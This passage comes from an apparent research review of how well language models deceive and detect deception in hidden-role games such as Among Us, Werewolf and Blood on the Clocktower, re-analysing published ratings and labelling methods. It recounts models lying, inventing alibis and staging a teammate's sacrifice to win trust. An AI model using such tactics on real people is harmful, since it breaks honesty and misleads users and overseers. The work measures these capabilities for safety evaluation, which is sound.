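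They tested 14 models and used each model's Chatbot Arena rating as a measure of general ability. The ratings ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to 1377 for the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT. Models with higher ratings did better in both roles, and performance in each rose roughly linearly with rating. It rose faster for villagers, so a given gain in general ability brought a larger gain in detection than in deception.

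Engels and colleagues caution that special roles, teams of unequal ability, or a different number of mafiosi might change the result. Among Us has teams of unequal ability and a different number of deceivers, and it differs from their game in several other ways.

### One seat in five

When seats are assigned at random, one crewmate has less influence than one impostor. Suppose a team's strength is the average of its members' strengths. Replacing one player with a model that is 100 points better would then strengthen a team of two impostors by 50 points and a crew of five by 20. Since the rating formula ignores teammates, the better impostor would end up rated about 50 points above average and the better crewmate about 20. Even if models differed equally in both skills, their deception ratings would spread out two and a half times as far as their detection ratings.

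The published ratings roughly fit this pattern. On the chart that plots the two skills against each other, the detection axis covers 150 points and the deception axis covers 300. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso drew a line on this chart along which both ratings rise equally, and observed that most reasoning models are above it. If the seating compresses detection ratings more than deception ratings, a model that is above average at both skills will tend to be above that line even when it is equally good at them.

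Compression flattens a rising trend but doesn't remove it, so it can't fully explain why detection doesn't rise. Random variation could explain the rest. Each model played about 570 games as a crewmate, so chance alone gives its detection rating a standard error of about 15 points. The seating would reduce a real advantage of 100 points to 20, which random variation could easily hide.

The assumption about averages may be wrong. One persuasive crewmate could sway the whole crew and be worth far more than a fifth of the team, which would leave less compression to explain the result. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso released summaries of all their games, so somebody could settle this by fitting a model that includes every player's teammates. *Hidden role games as a trusted model eval*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests another approach. It would put one model at a time into a fixed set of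 baseline games, so that the other players are the same for every model tested.

Engels and colleagues' design has no such compression, because changing the villagers' model changes all five villagers. But whenever the two models differ, the mafioso is the only player with its own writing style, and the villagers might vote it out for that reason. In *Carrot-Parsnip*, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes voted out an honest outsider because of its style. If stronger villagers are better at noticing an unfamiliar style, part of the steep rise in detection comes from noticing style instead of detecting lies.

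### Winning without catching anyone

In Among Us, impostors can win without lying convincingly, by killing quickly or running out the clock, and crewmates can win without identifying an impostor, by finishing their tasks. Both ratings therefore measure more than skill at deceiving or detecting deception. This affects the crewmates' rating more directly, because tasks require no judgement about other players.

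In a separate set of 400 games between Phi-4 and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 did better as a crewmate and Llama did better as an impostor. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso took this as support for their conclusion, but efficient task completion by the crew would produce the same pattern. It is a poor explanation for the flat trend in the main tournament, though, because more capable models should be at least as good at following a list of tasks, which would have raised their crewmate ratings.

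Among Us also gives the deceiver more to do than Mafia does. An impostor chooses when to kill, where to be seen and which task to fake, while a mafioso chooses a victim and then talks. Training that improves planning over many steps could easily help impostors more than crewmates. In that case the result would still be real, but for games or jobs in which the deceiver controls much of what the others see.

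Mafia has a limit that works in the opposite direction. Its villagers can win fairly often by playing at random, although Engels and colleagues remark that random players almost never win their games other than debate. By the lottery recurrence given earlier, five villagers who drew lots would beat a single mafioso in 37.5% of games that begin with a day and 47% of those that begin with a night. Even a perfect mafioso could therefore win at most 62.5% of games against them, a lead of about 89 Elo points.

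According to the LessWrong post, skilled play should drift towards this limit, for much the same reasons that Braverman and colleagues give. So a game like this limits how much skill at deception Elo can measure, however capable models become. The models of early 2025 were probably too clumsy for the limit to matter much when they played the mafioso. As a villager, a weak model that others can talk into the wrong vote may do worse than one that votes blindly, so part of the measured improvement in detection may come from models no longer doing worse than blind voting.

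### Different models and different yardsticks

Only two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, played in both tournaments. Most of Engels and colleagues' models were older and weaker, and none was a reasoning model of the kind that did so well in Among Us. Their results cover the range in which models go from barely following a game to playing it competently. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's results are more informative about models beyond that range.

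Both findings might therefore be right. Detection could improve rapidly while models are learning to keep track of who said what, then slow down as deception keeps improving. Engels and colleagues allow for such a plateau in their general theory, in which a model needs a minimum level of ability to play a game, and ability beyond a higher level brings no further advantage. They did not report a plateau in Mafia, but none of their models was strong enough to show whether one comes later.

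The measures of capability also differ. Engels and colleagues ranked models by people's preferences among chatbots, which they acknowledge is an imperfect measure of intelligence and may partly reflect how well a model suits human tastes. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used release dates and type of training. A recent model isn't necessarily more capable, so a trend by date is a weaker test of whether detection improves with ability.

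### A second deceiver

Among Us has two impostors, while Engels and colleagues' game has one mafioso, who has no partner to vouch for it. Transcripts from a Werewolf tournament run by the French startup Foaster illustrate how a partner can help. Each game had two wolves and four villagers, and each side consisted of copies of one model. Foaster built on Werewolf Arena, a 2024 system from Google Research in which players bid to speak next. It replaced the bidding with three rounds of discussion in which players who want to defend themselves speak first, then those who want to accuse somebody, then those with a neutral analysis.

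In one game, the seer correctly accuses Bob, a wolf played by Grok 4. Bob replies that he is the real seer and his accuser is the wolf. In Mini-Mafia, the villager would have to choose between these two equally supported claims. Here, Bob's fellow wolf, Hugo, also says he trusts Bob, and the one remaining villager joins the wolves in voting out the seer.

In another game, two wolves played by Grok 4 give themselves away by working together. They defend each other so promptly that a villager played by Qwen3 remarks on it, and another villager notices that one wolf's only votes in an election came from himself and his partner. The villagers eliminate one wolf and poison the other. A second deceiver creates more opportunities for skilful play but also more evidence, so it is hard to predict whether adding one should reward skill at deception or at detection more. Nobody has yet run the same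 tournament with one deceiver and then with two.

Foaster gives each model separate ratings as wolf and as villager. Each of the seven models played ten matches against every other model, for a total of 60, with about 30 in each role. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 came first with 1492 points and won 96.7% of its matches (58 of 60). Its lead is convincing, but 30 matches per role make the separate ratings too imprecise to show whether the other models differed more in deception or in detection.

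### The Kaggle Werewolf leaderboard

Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle added Werewolf to their public Game Arena in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents the game as a test of how well a model can detect manipulation and how well it can deceive. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the first two places in the opening standings of 22 January.

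The opening leaderboard shows one "Equilibrium Rating" for each model and its average cost per game, with no separate ratings for wolves and villagers. A model's position could therefore reflect skill at either deceiving or detecting. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) introduces the game as a test of communication, teamwork and deduction from incomplete information, and does not list lying among the skills.

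The term "equilibrium rating" also appears in research on alternatives to Elo, which may be the source of Kaggle's method. *Reevaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* examines whether a rising Elo score reflects progress across all the skills that matter. An Elo rating depends on which opponents are in the field, so a model can raise its rating by exploiting a weakness that many of them share. An equilibrium rating instead weights opponents by how much they would matter if everyone strategically chose which model to enter. This could help with opponents like Grok 4's wolves, whose tactics worked on some villagers and failed against others, but it would still combine skill at lying and skill at detection in one number unless it were calculated separately for each side.

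### Blood on the Clocktower

The most recent of these tournaments uses Blood on the Clocktower, a more complex game similar to Werewolf. Almost every player has a special power. Evil players know their teammates, and their leader, the Demon, kills a player each night. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Good players use their powers to gather information, but the game sometimes gives them false information, so even an honest report may be wrong.

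Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. Patel, a podcast host, spent about $20,000 on the games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Patel gives Astra a 92% win rate against Opus 4.6, which is what the Elo formula predicts for that gap. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, reports a larger gap, with Astra 580 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March.

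These are large gains for half a year, but a combined rating does not show how much came from better lying and how much from better detection. Blanco reports that OpenAI's lead over Anthropic came from playing on the good team, where its models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. The two companies' models were nearly level at lying. Detection therefore still varied enough among the strongest models of late 2026 to decide which developer came first. This does not fit well with the idea that all frontier models detect about equally well, though a comparison between two companies does not show a trend over time.

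One of Patel's games shows why scepticism about isolated evidence matters. Astra, playing the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. An evil teammate whose power did not depend on staying alive suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate. A good player then used a genuine power to learn the dead player's role and announced that he had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player, and evil won.

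The good players had checked a fact correctly, but they wrongly inferred that somebody who had exposed an evil player must be good. An evil player could have done so just as easily. Diana made a similar mistake in Mini-Mafia when she trusted Alice because Alice had correctly called her a villager. Astra's team had planned the sacrifice in private, which also made this deception more deliberate than most in the older games.

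### Both sides of the same leaderboard

An independent website, Clocktower Radio, publishes separate win rates for 25 models in the same game, and these offer a better test of the disagreement. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, two models play each match twice, swapping teams while the roles stay the same, so every model meets the same opponents as good and as evil. The standings include models up to GPT-5.5 and date from after the site switched from Elo to a Bradley-Terry rating in April 2026.

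Dividing the 25 models by overall rank and averaging the win rates within each group gives the following figures.

| Models | Won as good | Won as evil |
|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 77% | 57% |
| Middle 9 | 62% | 36% |
| Bottom 8 | 36% | 28% |

The middle group's Elo ratings are about 190 points higher than the bottom group's when playing good, but only about 65 points higher when playing evil. From the middle group to the top, the gains are about 120 points as good and 145 as evil. The gap between the good and evil gains is too large to attribute to chance in the first comparison, but within the margin of error in the second. Among the weaker models, then, play on the good side improves much faster with overall strength than play on the evil side, as detection did in Engels and colleagues' experiment. Among the stronger ones, deception improves at least about as fast as play on the good side.

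This supports the idea that the two 2025 tournaments covered different parts of the same curve. However, the top group was clearly better on the good side than the middle group, which does not support Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's stronger conclusion that detection stops improving at the frontier. Their trend is probably flat largely because a single crewmate has little influence on the game.

Winning as good depends on more than detecting lies, though. Good players have to combine many pieces of information from their powers, and a weak model may fail at that without believing any lie. They can also lose through a single blunder, because evil normally wins at once if they execute a good player called the Saint. This happened 61 times in 1,322 games. Some of these executions followed a clever deception, and others may have been careless. DeepSeek V3.2 won only 13% of its games as good but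 37% as evil, which could mean that it was gullible or that it couldn't keep track of the evidence.

The program that runs the game also affects the ratings. Patel's and Blanco's figures together put GPT-5.4 about 150 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that it would win about 30% of games between the two. Clocktower Radio puts GPT-5.4, on a low reasoning setting, 42 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. The site's margins of error, 55 and 77 points, are probably too small to explain the discrepancy of about 190 points. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* lists a fault, corrected on 28 April 2026, that had ended some games incorrectly, and the two games of a match did not share the same random setup until 17 April. Differences of a few dozen points between two models are therefore weak evidence of which is the better liar or detector, even when both leaderboards use the same game.

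## Scoring single statements and beliefs

In one experiment in *Lies We Can See*, the three-dimensional Minecraft version of Among Us, crewmates won 105 of 192 games, 98 by completing their missions and only 7 by voting out the impostors. A rating based on such wins would barely measure how well a crew catches liars.

To measure deception more directly, researchers have labelled what players say and do during a game and interrupted games to ask players whom they suspect. Both methods can separate lying and detection from the rest of play. Unlike win rates, they also require somebody to decide which statements were deceptive.

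### Deception by action

Each game in *Lies We Can See* has six crewmates and two impostors, all played by AI models that can process images. Two of the designers read the logs of 48 games and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, from inventing an alibi to following a victim before a kill. The model Qwen3.6-27B then labelled the 192 games. As evidence of intent, it had one-line private notes in which impostors gave their reasons for moving, faking missions and killing. Its labels matched human labels almost as closely as two people's matched each other (0.71 against 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

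The next table shows the correlation between how often an act occurred in a game and whether the impostors won. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Impostor's act | Correlation with winning |
|---|---|
| Taking account of witnesses when killing | +0.43 |
| Fleeing after a kill | +0.41 |
| Deliberately not reporting a body | +0.27 |
| Answering an accusation with another | +0.16 |
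| Giving false eyewitness testimony | +0.06 |
| Inventing an alibi | −0.02 |
| Pretending to do a mission | −0.07 |

On these figures, impostors won more through their actions than through what they said. But impostors win mainly by killing crewmates until the numbers are even, so any act that accompanies a kill will be more common in the games they win, even if it fools nobody. Comparing careful kills with careless ones would be a better test. Alibis, by contrast, could help impostors and still be no more common in winning games, because an impostor usually needs one when others already suspect it. The designers caution that some acts they labelled deceptive may simply be good play.

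They then compared 12 models over 1,152 games and analysed the three most and three least successful impostors. Kimi-K2.5 won 67% of its games as the impostor and seemed to do so by talking, with outright falsehoods making up 43% of its deceptive acts. The top impostor, Gemini 3 Flash, relied more on blending in. Two models with higher shares of falsehoods than Kimi-K2.5 won less often. Qwen3.5-9B, at 44%, won 37% of its games, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 51%, won 47%. Kimi-K2.5 may have told better lies than these two, but the counts don't measure how good the lies were.

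The physical deception also depended on a map that showed every player the others' last known positions. The designers included it in the main experiments because impostors with only a first-person view killed nobody in ten games.

### Vague statements in 1,100 games

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) focused on speech. They ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with four to eight players, and Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, played every role. Google's Gemini sorted deceptive statements into falsification (stating something known to be false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts) and equivocation (misleading others by being vague). It classified 91.2% as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment. The rest were missing or uninterpretable.

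No type of deception predicted who won. The odds ratio for equivocation was 1.00, so one more equivocal statement made no difference to the odds of winning. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But every ejection follows a meeting in which all the survivors speak, so the increase may only reflect that longer games contain more statements of every kind.

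The 91% figure is hard to interpret because the categories do not include honest speech. One of the paper's examples of equivocation is a player saying they were near Storage earlier but didn't really see what happened. An honest crewmate could say the same. Gemini also applied the categories to crewmates' speech, and equivocation dominated there too.

Comparing Gemini with human coders does little to settle the matter. On a sample of 50 statements, two people agreed with each other on 73% of the labels, and Gemini agreed with people on 86%. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the full set, a coder who answered "equivocation" every time would have matched Gemini on about 91%.

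The rarity of outright lies is easier to believe, at least for this model. In a separate analysis, Gemini classified 98% of all statements as directives, which are attempts to get others to do something. Proposing that everyone check a particular room is a directive, and it can hardly be a lie because it asserts nothing. Other models do lie outright. The labelling model counted 692 invented alibis in the 192 Minecraft games, which used GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6-27B.

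### Asking players whom they suspect

Because a lie succeeds when it affects what somebody believes, Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, built AmongUs-X, a version of Among Us in which players report their beliefs as they play. Each game has four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models. A single model played every role in 1,920 games, and in the other 6,798 one model played the crew and another the impostors.

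The program questions every living player twice per meeting, once before the discussion and again after it, just before the vote. Each player states the probability that each of the others is an impostor and how it is inclined to vote. For the 11 open models, the program also asks whether a given player is the impostor and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. This gives a second measure of the model's suspicion that does not depend on the number it writes down.

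Mirakhor calculates eight measures from these answers and the game's records. The main ones for detection and deception are simple averages. Let *b* be a player's stated probability that another player is an impostor, and *y* be 1 if that other player is an impostor and 0 if not. The detection score is 1 minus the average of (*b* − *y*)² over the other players, so a perfect detector scores 1.

Deceptive efficacy is the average fall in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor during a meeting. Suppose a player is an impostor, and three crewmates put the probability of this at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 before the discussion and at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 after it. Their suspicion has risen by 0.1 on average, so deceptive efficacy is −0.1.

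The table lists all eight measures and their correlations with the models' ratings, which are based on win rates in each role. It covers games between different models.

| Measure | What it captures | Crew rating | Impostor rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Accuracy of beliefs about who the impostors are | +0.81 | – |
| Deceptive efficacy | Fall in crewmates' suspicion of the impostor | – | +0.22 |
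| Social influence | Change in how the other players intend to vote | +0.39 | +0.01 |
| Belief volatility | Change in the player's own suspicions | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Consensus | Agreement within a side on whom to vote for | +0.83 | +0.50 |
| Alibi grounding | Match between rooms claimed and rooms visited | +0.42 | +0.18 |
| Coordination: shared alibis | Overlap between the rooms teammates claim | −0.42 | −0.12 |
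| Coordination: spread | Distance between teammates on the map | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Objective viability | Progress on tasks or kills, combined with survival | −0.44 | +0.47 |

### Where ratings and beliefs disagree

Highly rated crews were good at detection and voted together, so wins by the honest side reflect the skill researchers want to measure. Impostors' ratings had little to do with their deceptive efficacy. When models played against themselves, deceptive efficacy was negative for all 21, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone.

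That conclusion is too strong. Crewmates share what they saw during a discussion, so suspicion of a guilty player will usually rise even if that player lies well. Suppose honest testimony alone would have raised suspicion of an impostor from 0.3 to 0.8, but a clever lie held it to 0.4. The lie worked, but deceptive efficacy is −0.1 because suspicion still rose. Evidence favours the truth on average, so if crewmates updated their beliefs perfectly, their average suspicion of a real impostor could never fall, whatever the impostor said.

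The average also doesn't show individual successes. The model that scored −0.005 had a standard deviation of 0.15 across 311 observations, so suspicion must have fallen in some of those meetings, and probably in many.

The correlations also don't clearly show that survival matters more than deception. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to 0.6, and one of 0.47 with values from about 0.03 to 0.75. In games with a single impostor, ratings correlated with deceptive efficacy (0.36 and 0.48 in the two versions) at least as strongly as with objective viability (0.35 and 0.40). Objective viability also includes the share of crewmates killed, which is close to a measure of progress towards a win.

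When models played against themselves, the correlation between deceptive efficacy and impostor wins was 0.65, although Mirakhor calls the relationship essentially flat. This correlation isn't good evidence that deception wins games, because the listeners were copies of the impostor, and a model that is poor at detection makes its own impostors look persuasive.

### How much did the crews detect?

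The detection scores look high, but they need a baseline. One baseline is a crewmate who knows only the number of impostors and gives every other player the same probability of being one. At the start of a game, this crewmate would earn the following scores.

| Game | Score from guessing | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.84 | 0.88 |
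| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The models could identify a lone impostor to some extent, but with two impostors, their stated beliefs were no more accurate than a guess based only on the game's rules.

The program also helps the players. It compares their claims with its records of who was where and marks contradictions in listeners' prompts with the words "LIE DETECTED". It gives impostors a menu of three ready-made lies and rejects statements in which they incriminate themselves. Mirakhor added these features because impostors in an earlier simulator confessed to kills and players described rooms they had never visited. The features make the game easier to study, but they also give players less need to compare claims with facts or invent plausible stories, which are large parts of detecting and telling lies.

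This matters for the tournaments' disagreement over whether detection or deception improves faster as models get stronger. In AmongUs-X, larger models were better at detecting impostors but no better at lowering suspicion, the reverse of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found in their version of Among Us. A stronger model has less chance to show its skill at deception when the program has already written the lies.

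Mirakhor argues that the stated beliefs are reliable because they are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the players given a 70% probability of being an impostor are impostors. But the calibration figures for games between different models can't be right, because they imply that only 2% to 6% of the players whom crewmates assessed were impostors, and under the rules it must be at least 20%. The figures for models playing against themselves imply a plausible share of impostors, and in those games the stated probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average. The detection scores don't show the same fault, so it may be confined to the calibration check.

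### Speakers who label their own statements

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, moved from beliefs about players to judgements of single statements. Their version of Werewolf has four villagers, two werewolves, a seer, and a doctor who can protect one player each night. Whenever a player speaks in a debate or explains a vote, it privately records whether the statement was deceptive and how confident it is in that answer. If the statement was deceptive, the player also picks a type:

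- omission, which withholds relevant information
- distortion, which exaggerates, minimises or reframes something true
- misdirection, which draws attention away from relevant facts
- fabrication, which is entirely false.

The other players privately judge the same statement. Each records whether it seems deceptive and gives a suspicion score *s* from 0, for full trust, to 1, for certainty that it is deceptive. The program combines this score with the observer's earlier suspicion of the speaker, *D*, to give an updated value:

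*D*(new) = 0.7*s* + 0.3*D*(old).

If an observer starts with a suspicion of 0.5 and rates the next statement 0.9, its suspicion rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If it then rates the next two statements 0.2 each, its suspicion falls to 0.37 and then to 0.25. Agarwal and colleagues chose the formula so that past evidence would temper overreactions, but it discounts that evidence quickly. After two more statements, the weight of the suspicious one is only 0.7 × 0.3², or about 6%. A werewolf could tell an obvious lie and regain most of the observer's trust with two bland remarks.

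Agarwal and colleagues scored the detectors by treating the speaker's own label as the truth. They report a precision of 71% to 73% and an accuracy of 52% across 100 games. They interpret this as caution by the players, who were usually right when they called a statement deceptive but missed many lies.

### Villagers who report deceiving

The speakers' labels undermine that interpretation. Werewolves marked 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive (76%), but villagers, who have no secret to protect, marked 107 of their 150 (71%). The rates for seers and doctors were similar. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers admitted to hedging and cautious omissions. Almost any short statement could count as deceptive under a definition that includes withholding relevant information.

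The paper's counts of correct and incorrect judgements show the effect on the results. Several players judge each statement, so there are more judgements than statements.

| Speaker's label | Peer called it deceptive | Peer called it honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 702 | 526 | 1,228 |
| Honest | 213 | 270 | 483 |

These counts give an accuracy of 57%, not 52%, and a precision of 77%. Since 72% of the judgements concerned statements that speakers had labelled deceptive, a detector that called every statement deceptive would have scored 72% on both measures. The reported precision therefore shows no skill, and the accuracy is well below this baseline.

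Peers distinguished deceptive from honest statements slightly better than chance. They flagged 57% of the statements labelled deceptive and 44% of those labelled honest, and the AUROC was 0.55 to 0.58. But their suspicion scores were poor probability estimates, with an average squared error between 0.26 and 0.29. Always answering 0.5 would have given a lower error, 0.25.

The meaning of 72% precision depends on the base rate of deception, and the paper gives several. According to the abstract, there were 7,320 statements and werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. The results section lists 324 analysed statements, 69.4% of them labelled deceptive, and a breakdown by type of deception lists 710, with 40% labelled deceptive. Flagging statements at random would give a precision equal to the base rate, so 72% would be more than twice as good as chance if 31% of all statements were deceptive,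 but about the same as chance if 69.4% were. The 324 statements may come from ten games instead of 100, since the reported average is 32.4 statements per game.

Even with consistent counts, the accuracy figure would measure how often listeners agree with speakers' labels for their own statements, not how often they detect lies. If a villager makes an honest but guarded remark and labels it deceptive, peers are marked wrong for trusting the villager and right for thinking the villager lied.

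Grouping statements by the speaker's role instead of by self-label does not improve the result. On average, peers flagged 60% of werewolves' statements and 50% of villagers', but they also flagged 62% of the seer's and 61% of the doctor's. They flagged 58% of omissions, 40% of fabrications and 51% of statements labelled honest, which contradicts Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that omissions tend to escape notice while fabrications get caught.

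### What a trustworthy label would require

Checking statements against the game's records would avoid relying on the speaker's opinion, but a false statement isn't necessarily a lie. When Mirakhor turned off the program's check on what players said, about 26% of crewmates' statements in meetings contained hallucinations. The stored prompts show what the speaker had been told, so researchers can use them to tell such mistakes from lies, as with Bob's alibi in Hoodwinked.

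Judging whether a true but misleading statement is deceptive requires evidence of the speaker's purpose. The private notes in *Lies We Can See* are better evidence than the self-labels in WOLF, because an impostor writes the notes to explain what it is doing and doesn't have to decide whether that counts as deception. The notes cover physical actions, but having the impostor write a similar note before each statement would extend the method to speech. These notes could still be wrong or incomplete, so researchers would have to check them against what the player does next.

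*AVCORP* criticises existing labels, including those in WOLF, for failing to connect what a player says with why the player says it. It uses a simplified Avalon with only good and evil players, one of whom is a good "Investigator". The Investigator might infer that a suspect is being ambiguous because the suspect believes ambiguity will delay an accusation. A label of deceptive intent should capture this kind of reasoning. But the inference is the detector's theory about the speaker, and researchers would need the speaker's own record of its reasoning to check it.

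Whether the statement misled anyone is a separate question, and software-run games are unusually well suited to answering it. Researchers could restart a meeting from the same point, replace the suspect statement with silence or an honest answer, and ask the listeners again whom they suspect. Repeating this several times would average out the randomness in the models' replies. The difference in suspicion with and without the statement would show its effect, which comparing beliefs before and after a meeting cannot isolate.

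Labellers should also assess statements by players on the honest side, using the same rules, without knowing anyone's role, and with the option to label a statement honest. Players on the honest side will occasionally deceive for good reasons, as a seer does when hiding from the werewolves. But if ordinary villagers appear to deceive about as often as werewolves, the labellers are probably mistaking caution or vagueness for deception, and a detector that matches their labels has not learned to detect lies.

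## AI judges compared with human judges

Hidden-role games make it fairly simple to test whether AI judges catch deceivers better than people do. If judges only have to name the deceivers, their answers can be checked against the players' roles, so no one has to label individual statements. The result could depend on who is lying as well as who is judging, since a judge who is good at catching human deceivers may do badly with language models. This gives four combinations of human or AI judge and human or AI deceiver.

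Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of decades of psychological studies of people judging whether other people are lying. Yoo and Kim (2024), in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, asked GPT-4 to find the mafiosi in games between people. Kao and colleagues tested a related model, GPT-4-Turbo, on both games between people and games between AIs, while Cui and colleagues tested five AI judges on single speeches by AI players. Studies of people judging AI deceivers are the hardest to find. The best example is a game by Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, where a person questions two chatbots and decides which one is deceptive.

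| | Human liar | AI liar |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judge** | Bond and DePaulo: 54% of statements judged correctly (chance 50%). Mafia players, as calculated by Yoo and Kim: 31% of bystanders' votes went to a mafioso (chance about 30%) | Candussio and colleagues: 57% chose the deceptive chatbot out of two (chance 50%) |
| **AI judge** | At least one of two mafiosi found. Yoo and Kim: 81% of transcripts (chance about 39%). Kao and colleagues: 59% (chance 40%) | Kao and colleagues: at least one of two mafiosi found in 52% of transcripts (chance 38%). Cui and colleagues: 61% to 70% of single speeches judged correctly (chance 50%) |

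The percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks differ too much. For example, a random guess is less likely to identify at least one of two mafiosi than to judge a single statement correctly, and some judges had far more text to work with.

### People judging people

Bond and DePaulo's figure of 54% accuracy comes from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, people without training or special aids heard or watched strangers speak for under a minute each and decided who was lying. In nearly all the experiments, half of the statements were lies. People correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they tended to believe what they heard.

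At those rates, a person judging ten Mafia players would accuse about one of the two mafiosi and three of the eight bystanders. Only 23% of the accusations would be right, compared with 20% if the person accused players at random.

Playing Mafia by text chat removes faces and voices, but this may not matter much. Bond and DePaulo found that people reading transcripts detected lies about as well as people who could hear the speaker, and better than people watching silent video. People who talked with the liar were not significantly better at detecting lies than observers were. However, Bond and DePaulo excluded experiments in which the speakers role-played imaginary people, so their 54% figure doesn't measure how well people detect lies in hidden-role games.

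The best figure for Mafia itself comes from Ibraheem and colleagues' games between people recruited online. Yoo and Kim found that an average of 31% of bystanders' votes went to a mafioso in the 15 games they used for testing (their text gives 29%, but their table supports the higher figure). If a game starts with ten players and both mafiosi survive the first day, a bystander on the second day chooses among seven other players, two of whom are mafiosi, so a random vote is right 29% of the time. The real bystanders were right 33% of the time on the second day. They were probably not much better than chance, though these were short games with only a few hundred words of conversation, and experienced players might do better.

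### GPT-4 reads human Mafia games

Yoo and Kim made 31 partial transcripts from the 15 games, each running from the start of a game to the end of its second, third or fourth day. They replaced the players' names with codes and removed the roles of players who had died. GPT-4 then had to reason step by step and name two suspects.

GPT-4 named at least one mafioso in 25 of the 31 transcripts (81%) and both in six. Yoo and Kim calculated that random guessing would find at least one 33% of the time, but they drew the guesses from 12 players even when a game had fewer. With the actual average of just under ten players, guessing would succeed about 39% of the time. GPT-4 was still far above that baseline, while GPT-3.5 was only slightly above it, with 13 out of 31 (42%).

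To compare GPT-4 with the players, Yoo and Kim asked it to choose just one suspect and to exclude players who had been executed. It was right in 14 of the 31 transcripts, or 45%, compared with 31% for the bystanders. Yoo and Kim concluded that GPT-4 had surpassed human accuracy.

The evidence for this is weak. The gap of 14 percentage points would be only about 1.3 standard errors even if the 31 transcripts were independent, and they aren't, because many come from the same games. GPT-4 and the bystanders both scored 33% on the second day, so the whole advantage comes from 16 later transcripts. Long games are also a biased sample of human play, because a game continues only if the bystanders have failed to vote out both mafiosi. In those games, the mafiosi have had several nights to kill the players most likely to expose them.

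GPT-4 and the bystanders also had different information. The transcripts ended after the result of the day's vote, so GPT-4 could see votes that the bystanders had not seen when they began deciding. But each bystander knew that he or she was innocent and learned the roles of eliminated players, which GPT-4 did not.

When Yoo and Kim removed the votes from the transcripts, the share in which GPT-4 found at least one mafioso fell from 81% to 65%. When they left only the votes, the share fell to 23%, which is worse than guessing, so GPT-4 evidently needed the conversation to make sense of the votes.

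The AI judge's explanations are less impressive than its score. In one game it correctly named players P2 and P7. It suspected them because they had voted for the same person on the first day, and grew more suspicious when they voted for different people on the second, which it took as an attempt to deflect suspicion. Voting patterns are not much use as evidence if both agreement and disagreement suggest guilt. The judge may have reached the correct answer because of something else in the transcript.

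Outside games, there is better evidence that software can beat people at detecting human lies. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment with transcripts of interviews that included unexpected questions. Ordinary people judged 54.7% correctly and experts 59.4%, while trained algorithms scored 69.4% or 77.3%, depending on which features of the text they used. But such algorithms often do much worse on a new kind of material. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that automated methods sometimes outperform people, but rarely by enough to persuade researchers to abandon human judgement.

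### Are AI deceivers harder to catch?

Kao and colleagues also used Ibraheem and colleagues' games, but as a benchmark for AI deceivers. They compared 28 human games with 35 games played by GPT-4o, and had GPT-4-Turbo name two suspects after each day. It named at least one mafioso in 58 of 111 partial transcripts of the AI games (52.3%) and 51 of 87 from the human games (58.6%). Kao and colleagues concluded that language models deceive better than people in this setting.

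The difference is too small to support that conclusion. Treating every transcript as an independent test, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.523 × 0.477/111 + 0.586 × 0.414/87) ≈ 0.071,

or 7.1 percentage points. The observed gap of 6.4 points is about 0.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The transcripts are not independent, since the transcript for the third day of a game contains those for the first and second. If each game counted only once, the gap would be about half a standard error.

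The chance baselines also differ because the human games had slightly fewer players, which made guessing easier. In Kao and colleagues' simulations, the baseline was 40.3% for the human games and 37.8% for the AI games. The judge therefore beat chance by 18.3 points on human games and 14.5 points on AI games, a gap of less than 4 points.

Breaking the results down by day shows where it comes from.

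| Transcript up to | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
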